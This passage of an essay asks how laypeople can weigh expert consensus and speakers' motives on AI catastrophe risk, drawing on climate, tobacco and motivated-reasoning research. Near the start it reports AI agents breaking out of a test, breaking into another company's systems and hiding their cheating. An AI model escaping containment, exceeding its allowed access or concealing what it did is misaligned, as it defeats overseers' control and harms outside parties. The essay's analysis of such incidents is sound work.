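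Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, describes three reactions to a breach by OpenAI's models during a test. Some people were impressed that the models were so good, others were frightened for the same reason, and a third group blamed the people running the test. OpenAI had lowered the models' guardrails for the test, and Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* also reported that some experts thought OpenAI was wrongly blaming the technology. Klonick sides with the third group. She accepts that the safety community can plausibly claim vindication, but says people can acknowledge that the incident happened without agreeing that it was a step towards catastrophe.

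Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, go further and say the system didn't fail at all. They argue that developers who give agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforce the rules should expect harmful shortcuts. They criticise the UN panel for concentrating on the model instead of the company.

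In announcing the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said the default interpretation and immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, but its more serious concern was that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Yoshua Bengio said researchers had long named three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system.

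Weak containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried to or why they hid their cheating. Tucker and colleagues attribute this behavior to how developers built and tested the agents. Safety researchers would mostly agree, since "misaligned" is roughly their term for a system that pursues its objective by means its makers didn't want. So part of the disagreement is about whom to blame. The remaining factual disagreement is whether careful engineering would keep working as agents became more capable.

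Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel treated the agents' written reasoning as a record of their motives, as when it said that some "willingly took the risk of getting no reward". The panel had explained that it used words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour. The objection is a good reason to distrust claims about what the agents wanted. It has less force against the record of what they did, because that record doesn't depend on their notes being honest.

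Two people can accept all these facts and still disagree. Suppose both begin by giving a catastrophe a 10 percent chance, and both think that if AI is on course for one, a breach like this had a 90 percent chance of happening by now. They differ on how likely careless testing was to lead to such a breach even if AI is not on course for a catastrophe. If the first person puts that chance at 60 percent, her estimate of catastrophe should rise to about 14 percent. If the second puts it at 20 percent, his should rise to about 33 percent.

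Similar failures at several companies could come from shared careless habits or from shared training methods that produce misaligned goals, so they don't settle which explanation is right. Better evidence will come once companies have improved their containment. The critics' explanation, carelessness, will look stronger if agents then stop trying to break out, or try and always fail, and much weaker if they keep escaping well-built tests.

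Some people do reject the facts themselves. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a columnist compares people on social media who called the breach a marketing stunt to climate deniers who say that scientists are in it for the money. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The comparison is fair for anyone who says the breach was staged, since OpenAI's models had broken into another company and law enforcement was involved. It would be unfair to Klonick or Guido, who accept that the breach happened and dispute what caused it. The columnist thinks that AI companies are responsible for their models and also that they don't fully control them.

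The rival explanations lead to different remedies. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against extinction risk, renewed calls for an international ban on superintelligent AI. Klonick wants compulsory incident reports, independent audits of how companies test their models, and clear liability for harm to outsiders. She points out that people can support these measures without believing the models are about to go rogue. Someone who puts the risk at 14 percent and someone who puts it at 33 percent could both agree to them, while justifying a ban would require a much better estimate of the danger.

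### Panels modelled on the IPCC

If AI lacks a mature field, governments and scientists can try to build the institutions of one. Their usual model is the IPCC. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how it works. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists picks authors for their expertise while balancing countries, institutions and disciplines. The authors seek reasoned agreement instead of voting. Where they can't agree, they use standard terms for degrees of likelihood and may describe rival interpretations. Outsiders review several drafts. Governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

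Bommasani says that AI has institutions for gathering evidence but not for forming a consensus about it. His main example is the *International AI Safety Report*. Countries at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit in Britain commissioned it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, from February 2026. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content. The advisers gave only technical feedback on the *Second Key Update* (2025), a shorter report published between editions.

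This arrangement is faster than the IPCC's and protects the authors from political pressure, but governments can more easily ignore a text they haven't approved line by line. It also leaves the main disagreement unresolved. According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, the 2025 edition recorded that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some saw a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity. A layperson can learn more from this honest summary than from a forced agreement.

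The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI looks more like the IPCC. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. It publishes shorter briefs and yearly reports, which are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The UN doesn't review or approve its findings. Its mandate leaves out military AI, which is a serious gap for anyone worried about catastrophe. Its *Preliminary Report*, from July 2026, also raises the evidence dilemma. The next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in May 2027.

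At the July launch, Bengio said science could not currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI wouldn't cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). He was describing a harm that nobody can rule out rather than forecasting one, and the panel's September brief gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticizes the panel's definition of AI, which represents the consensus of all 40 members, for not mentioning the people who develop and train the systems. He thinks the panel was trying to be neutral. If so, the definition is a mild case of a familiar problem, in which a group reaches agreement by leaving out what its members or readers might dispute.

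Bommasani made his proposal before the UN panel existed. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, to organise the search for consensus. He suggests starting small, with a standing working group, a special track for policy papers, and debates with audience surveys before and after. The first topics would be which tests of AI models are trustworthy and how to decide which models a law should cover. AI researchers have expertise in both, and progress on the tests would help supply the shared standards the field lacks.

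Some people think a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and he replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on it. Others think AI researchers disagree too much, and he replies that climate scientists did too, and that opponents can still agree on how to measure what they disagree about. The second reply is only partly convincing, because climate scientists shared a physical theory when they disagreed. Governments created the IPCC in 1988, nine years after Charney's group had estimated a range for the warming. They have created panels for AI before anyone has produced a comparable range for the risk of catastrophe, and a panel can't produce one without the evidence, even if its members agree.

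NeurIPS also depends heavily on the AI industry for money and attendance. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this dependence with rules like those it uses for reviewers' conflicts of interest.

He also mentions a criticism of the IPCC that matters more for AI. Because its authors look for agreement, they often concentrate on expected outcomes they can quantify and may play down extreme ones. Bommasani notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. An AI panel could therefore reach a solid consensus on many useful questions but have little to say about the extreme risks that frighten people.

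Bommasani warns that several bodies working in parallel could fragment the search for a common view. But if NeurIPS used different people and methods and reached the same conclusion as the two panels that Bengio helps to lead, a layperson would learn more than from one larger panel. The surveys could also help, provided that NeurIPS asked researchers privately for their own estimates before they could follow one another in the debate.

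## How motives shape the acceptance and rejection of consensus

People who dislike an expert panel's conclusion may reject it even when the panel has done careful work, and the panel's members may themselves want a particular conclusion. *Motivated reasoning* is judging evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. People on each side of the disputes about climate and AI accuse the other of it. Many of these accusations are plausible, so a layperson needs to know what they prove.

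### How people reach the conclusions they want

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed decades of psychology experiments and distinguished two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer. People with a directional goal still look for a justification that would convince a neutral observer, and give up the conclusion if they can't find one. This search is biased because they remember facts that help their case and don't notice that they have left out others.

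In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the health risks as serious. Among men, consumption made no difference. Men presumably had much the same beliefs about caffeine beforehand, so the most likely explanation is that women who consumed a lot were less convinced because the claim threatened them.

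Comparisons like this matter because many older experiments lacked them. Smokers, for example, were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on smoking. They may not have wanted to believe it, but they may also have thought smoking was fairly safe before they read it. Kunda accepts that this objection applies to much of the research.

Researchers can get around the problem by assigning motives at random. In one experiment, people read about a witness who said that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green. They also learned how common green cars were. Most people ignore how common the cars are, but those who had to answer as the green car company's lawyer used this fact when it helped their client. Kunda cautions that these participants may just have thought harder about the whole case.

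People who expect to justify their judgments to others tend to think more carefully and show less bias. In Philip Tetlock's experiments, this effect appeared only when people knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments.

### Values, skill and unwelcome solutions

Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman applied this research to expert consensus in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011). They showed about 1,500 American adults a picture and the impressive credentials of an invented scientist. Everyone then read an extract from his book, but the researchers randomly varied whether he warned about climate change or played it down.

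When a scientist warned about climate change, 88 percent of people with egalitarian and communal values accepted him as a trustworthy expert, compared with only 23 percent of people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom. The second group was much more willing to accept him when he played down the danger. The patterns were similar for nuclear waste and gun laws. Someone who judges expertise this way can sincerely report that most experts agree with her, because she doesn't count people who disagree as experts.

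Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, tested whether people who understand science better are less prone to this. They surveyed 1,540 Americans, measuring their skill with numbers and their knowledge of basic science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. They also asked respondents to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. The egalitarian group gave an average rating of 7.4 and the hierarchical group 3.15.

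The gap was wider among people who scored higher on science and numeracy. Those people worried slightly more about climate change if they were in the egalitarian group, and slightly less if they were in the hierarchical group. Kahan and colleagues suggest that people have a good personal reason to think like their friends. An oil worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change may lose the goodwill of his colleagues, while his opinion has almost no effect on the climate. Clever people are also better at finding arguments for what their group already believes.

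The relationship was weak, however. Even in the hierarchical group, science and numeracy scores accounted for only about 1.4 percent of the variation in concern. The study was also a survey, so it can't show that skill caused the gap to widen. Kahan and colleagues said their explanation needed experimental tests.

People sometimes object mainly to what they would have to do about a problem. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this in four studies. In one, people read a forecast that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, along with a proposed response. According to The College Fix, 22 percent of Republicans agreed with the forecast when the response relied on government regulation, compared with 55 percent when it relied on the free market.

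The effect isn't confined to conservatives. In the fourth study, about crime, people who supported gun control were more sceptical of a claim about break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws. Campbell told Duke Today that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem" (*Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently*, 2014).

The cost of a remedy affects the threshold for acting on a danger but has no bearing on whether the danger exists. A person who dislikes regulation could accept the forecast and still reject the policy, but many people seem to find it easier to reject both.

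### Bias or reasonable distrust?

James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019) argue in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* that people in much of this research may be trying to be accurate but disagree about which sources to trust. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2020) also point out in *Thinking Clearly about Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* that researchers can randomly assign the messages people read but not their political party. Republicans and Democrats differ in their beliefs as well as their wishes, and either could explain how they react.

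A small calculation shows how far apart reasonable people can end up. Suppose two people hear a scientist warn of a danger. Both think there is a 50 percent chance that he is reliable and always tells the truth. Otherwise, he issues warnings half the time whether or not the danger is real. Before the warning, the first person thought the danger was 90 percent likely, and the second thought it was 10 percent likely.

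After the warning, the first person should be 64 percent confident that the scientist is reliable, and the second only 17 percent. They started with the same opinion of him, and neither wanted to reach a particular answer. Each judged him by what they already believed about the danger, as we would judge a stranger with a doctorate who told us that the moon was hollow. This kind of reasoning could have produced the results of the 2011 experiment.

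But the second person should still take the danger more seriously than before, because the scientist might be reliable. Her estimate should rise from 10 to 25 percent, and the first person's from 90 to 96. If people become *less* inclined to believe in a danger when a scientist warns of it, different levels of trust are a less natural explanation, because people would have to think that such warnings are more common when there is no danger.

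Druckman and McGrath's argument implies that an observer can't diagnose bias just because two people read the same evidence and reach different conclusions. Motives can still do harm, since someone may distrust climate scientists today because of wishful thinking years ago, even if they respond reasonably to each new report.

### Telling people what scientists agree on

If many people underestimate how widely scientists agree, telling them so might change their minds. In the *gateway belief model*, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden helped develop, people first correct their estimate of the consensus, then become more likely to believe in the problem and worry about it, and finally become more willing to support action.

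On Kahan's theory, people accept or dismiss experts according to their values, so news of a consensus should drive opposing groups further apart. In *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion* (2017), van der Linden and his colleagues replied that this had largely failed to happen. Kahan reanalysed one of their experiments and argued that the consensus message had changed people's estimates of the consensus but little else.

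Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) later ran a larger test, reported in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. They recruited 10,527 people, mostly online, and asked them to guess what share of climate scientists agreed that human-caused climate change was happening. The average guess was about 85 percent. Some participants then read that the figure was 97 percent, while a control group read that 97 percent of dentists recommend brushing twice a day. After a question about the film *Dune 2*, everyone guessed again and answered questions about their own views.

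The researchers measured each effect by comparing the difference between the groups with the normal spread of people's answers. The results are easier to picture as the chance that a randomly chosen person who read about climate scientists would give a higher answer than a randomly chosen person from the other group. With no effect, that chance would be 50 percent.

| What people reported | Size of effect | Approximate chance that the message reader's answer is higher |
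|---|---|---|
| Share of scientists who agree | 0.47 | 63% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 53% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 51% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The message clearly corrected people's beliefs about what scientists think. It changed their own beliefs about climate change slightly, and there was weak evidence that it had no direct effect on support for action. Adding that 88 percent of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference to beliefs, worry or support.

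Kahan's prediction fit the results poorly. People on the political right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates by more than others did, mainly because they had started further from the truth. But among people who started with the same estimate, those on the left tended to move further. Either a difference in trust or a difference in motive could explain this, so the test doesn't settle the older dispute.

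Van der Linden was one of the researchers, so he had a stake in the outcome. The team reduced the room for bias by publishing its analysis plan in advance, and it reported the disappointing result on support. The sample is a bigger limitation, because about 68 percent of participants had a university degree and the survey could not reach many people who use neither social media nor the internet. The message was also only one sentence in a survey that typically took six minutes, so the result is weak evidence of what years of news coverage might do.

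The weak effect on support needn't be a sign of irrationality, because a voter can learn that scientists agree about the cause of warming without learning how much a carbon tax would cost or who would pay it.

### Organised doubt

People can also mislead others by disguising a consensus. In December 1953, executives of American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss evidence that smoking caused disease. According to Kayser-Bril's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), they decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly. A 1969 internal memo at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson summed up the strategy with the words "Doubt is our product."

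The strategy works because the industry only has to keep people waiting for experts to agree, not win the argument. In the earlier example, four independent warnings raised a layperson's estimate of a danger from 10 to 77 percent. If a company then hires four people to deny the danger and she mistakes them for independent experts, her estimate will fall back to 10 percent. It would stay at 77 percent if she knew they would have denied the danger regardless of the truth.

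In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, a 2018 experiment, some participants read that 97 percent of climate scientists agreed and others read that only 63 percent did. As the title indicates, changing people's impression of the consensus shifted their beliefs. A company that sells a dangerous product therefore has a reason to make experts look more divided than they are.

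Fossil fuel companies used similar methods. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) compared later temperatures with projections that scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, made or reported between 1977 and 2003. It found that 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. The projections averaged about 0.2 °C of warming per decade. In 1999 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, publicly dismissed such projections as based on unproven models or speculation.

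ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public, and its scientists published some of their work in journals. Rahmstorf and Oreskes have argued publicly for the climate consensus for years, so they had views about the company before they compared its projections with actual temperatures. But the projections and the temperatures are on record, so anyone can check the comparison.

The Exxon case complicates the usual advice to ignore scientists with industry funding. Scientists paid by Exxon made good projections, but its executives later gave the public a distorted account. A company's internal research is usually more informative to a layperson than its public statements.

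### Who gains from which view of AI?

In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum warned that companies could use doubts about superintelligence as the tobacco industry had used doubts that smoking causes cancer. He called scepticism "politicised" when it has a purpose other than understanding the subject better. He saw only hints of this at the time, and accepted that the sceptics might be right.

Baum thought such a campaign could be unusually effective. Many of the people who understand AI best also build it, whereas tobacco agronomists were not the experts on cancer. Honest sceptics were already common among computer scientists, so companies wouldn't need to hire any. Some researchers also remembered the "AI winters", when grand promises failed and funding collapsed, and wanted to protect their field from another round of hype. Several of the companies also owned search engines or social networks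 that could influence what the public read.

He also pointed out that a company might do the opposite and express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril, of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks this is what happened. In March 2023, Elon Musk and others called for a pause in developing new language models, but Kayser-Bril says that none of the executives who signed went on to pause. European politicians were negotiating a law about discrimination, deepfakes and other existing harms. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating a warning about extinction and praising voluntary rules that the companies had designed.

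This history shows that talk of extinction can be useful to companies, but it is weaker evidence that they don't mean it. An executive who feared AI might still refuse to pause alone if they expected rivals to carry on, so a refusal doesn't settle whether the fear is sincere. Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about AI long before the leading companies existed, so they can't have invented the fear. They could still be using it to distract from other real dangers, even if the danger of extinction is real too.

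Staff at AI companies have reasons to play the risk down. Many hold shares that could lose value under strict regulation, and few people like to think their work might get everyone killed. People who expected AI to be disastrous may also have chosen another career. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, mention that this kind of selection could make AI researchers' estimates too low.

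But staff can also gain from sounding worried, because a technology that could end the world sounds worth investing in. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement on slowing AI kept their jobs and didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, so most of them probably gave up little by signing. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is better evidence of sincerity.

Safety advocates have interests too. They depend on donors who share their fears, and some have built careers and friendships around the danger. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years. After he gave a talk about their book at Harvard in March 2026, he and Greg Kestin, the Harvard physicist who had moderated the event, wrote up a survey of the talk's effect on the audience.

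Both before and after the talk, 89 of about 180 people estimated the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

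Kestin and Soares point out that ten experts are too few to support a firm conclusion, that the audience chose to come, and that some people may have felt pressure to give higher answers. They also reported the experts' answers even though these did not help Soares's cause, which counts slightly in the paper's favour. Still, a survey like this measures how persuasive a speaker was. A good talk in favour of a false claim could produce the same pattern, with newcomers moving towards the speaker's view while people who already knew the arguments kept their own.

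Critics of extinction talk have motives too. AlgorithmWatch campaigns about present harms, which compete with future ones for politicians' attention. Academics who have called the danger exaggerated have reputations to protect. Nearly everyone who knows much about AI has some motive of this kind.

### Trust and party

Americans are wary of the people who build AI. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes surveys that the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania ran between 2023 and 2025. On a five-point scale, people rated AI scientists 2.97 for trustworthiness and climate scientists 3.62. The gap was similar on the question of whether each field's work had unintended consequences, with AI scientists scoring 2.26 in 2024 and climate scientists 2.99.

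This distrust has had little to do with politics. Ideology explained 31 percent of the variation in how people saw climate science, but only 2 to 7 percent for AI. The lead researcher, Dror Walter, said AI hadn't yet become politicised in the United States.

Low trust in AI scientists could lead the public either to heed their warnings or to dismiss them. People who think the scientists are careless may find a catastrophe easy to believe in, while people who think they are dishonest may suspect that the warnings are advertising.

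Polls from 2026 show majorities of Americans in favour of more caution, with a gap between the parties. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five of them, four of which published results by party:

| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | AI is moving too quickly | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | Companies should slow down or stop | 68% | 41% |
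| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov, October | AI is advancing too quickly | 82% | 59% |

The gap was 10 points in January and 22 to 27 points in the autumn. In between, AI agents broke into outside systems, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, and Democrats began to use his position against him in the midterm campaign. The figures can't establish a trend toward a partisan divide like the one on climate change, because different pollsters asked different questions and two of the polls covered only registered voters.

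The lowest Republican figure came from the question about what companies should do. Campbell and Kay's theory would predict this, but motivated reasoning isn't the only possible explanation. A Republican can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a slowdown because she expects China to keep developing it.

Supporters of the two parties also agree on a lot about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, with similar shares in both parties. The parties differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries. If politicians tie concern about the danger to one party, as happened with climate change, people may start to judge AI experts by which party they seem to help.

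### What does a motive prove?

A motive matters because it affects what a person would say if the facts were different. Suppose a layperson thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a product is dangerous. An independent tester will usually report what she finds. The manufacturer will almost always call the product safe. The table uses invented but plausible figures for how often each would make a statement:

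| Statement | How often, if the product is dangerous | How often, if it is safe | Estimate of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester calls it safe | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Manufacturer calls it safe | 90% | 99% | 48% |
| Tester calls it dangerous | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Manufacturer calls it dangerous | 10% | 1% | 91% |

The manufacturer's reassurance is almost no evidence of safety, because the layperson would have heard it whether or not it was true. It isn't evidence of danger either, so her estimate should stay close to the 50 percent it would be if the manufacturer had said nothing. People often treat the discovery of a motive as a refutation, but a self-interested source can still be right, as a tobacco company would be if it said water was harmless.

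A manufacturer's admission that its product is dangerous is far more informative than a claim that it is safe, because the manufacturer would hardly ever admit danger without a reason. Lawyers call such an admission a statement against interest. Exxon's internal climate projections were one, since they forecast trouble for the company's main product.

To use this rule, the layperson has to know which claim serves the speaker's interest, and with AI this is often unclear. Suppose a company gains attention by calling its product dangerously powerful, and would do so 20 percent of the time if the danger were real and 10 percent if it weren't. Its warning should raise her estimate that the danger is real only from 50 to 67 percent. She can learn more by checking whether the company supports specific rules that would cost it money, such as compulsory outside audits of its own models, because it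 gives up little by issuing a warning.

Sincere warnings can also be wrong. The biologists who asked to postpone their own experiments in 1974 had little to gain from exaggerating, yet most of their fears turned out to be excessive. When someone gives up a salary to issue a warning, greed is unlikely to be the motive, but she may still be mistaken, and she may have spent years among friends who share her fears.

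Motives matter less when outsiders can check the claim. If a campaigner publishes the logs of an AI agent breaking into a computer, other people can examine the logs, and her salary becomes almost irrelevant. If she says that her years of experience make her 30 percent confident of a catastrophe, other people have little to examine besides her own credibility. Most forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on this kind of personal judgment, so it is reasonable to ask about the forecasters' interests, provided that we ask the same of everyone.

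Questioning the motives of only one side can produce almost any answer. If the layperson who starts by putting the risk at 10 percent hears three warnings and three equally good reassurances, all independent, they cancel out and she should stay at 10. Throwing out either set will look to her like healthy scepticism. But if she throws out only the reassurances, because the speakers work in the industry, she will end up at 59 percent. If she throws out only the warnings, because the speakers raise money from fear, she will end up just below 1 percent.

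A reader can apply the same standard to both sides and still discount some speakers more than others. An executive with a billion dollars in shares has a stronger motive than a researcher on a university salary. To keep the standard the same, she can decide how much a given stake should count before she knows which side the speaker is on. She can also ask whether she would accept a study's methods if it had reached the opposite result. In a 1979 experiment that Kunda describes, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study that found it deterred crime and one that found it didn't. Both groups found more fault with the methods of the study they disagreed with, and both became more convinced of their original view.
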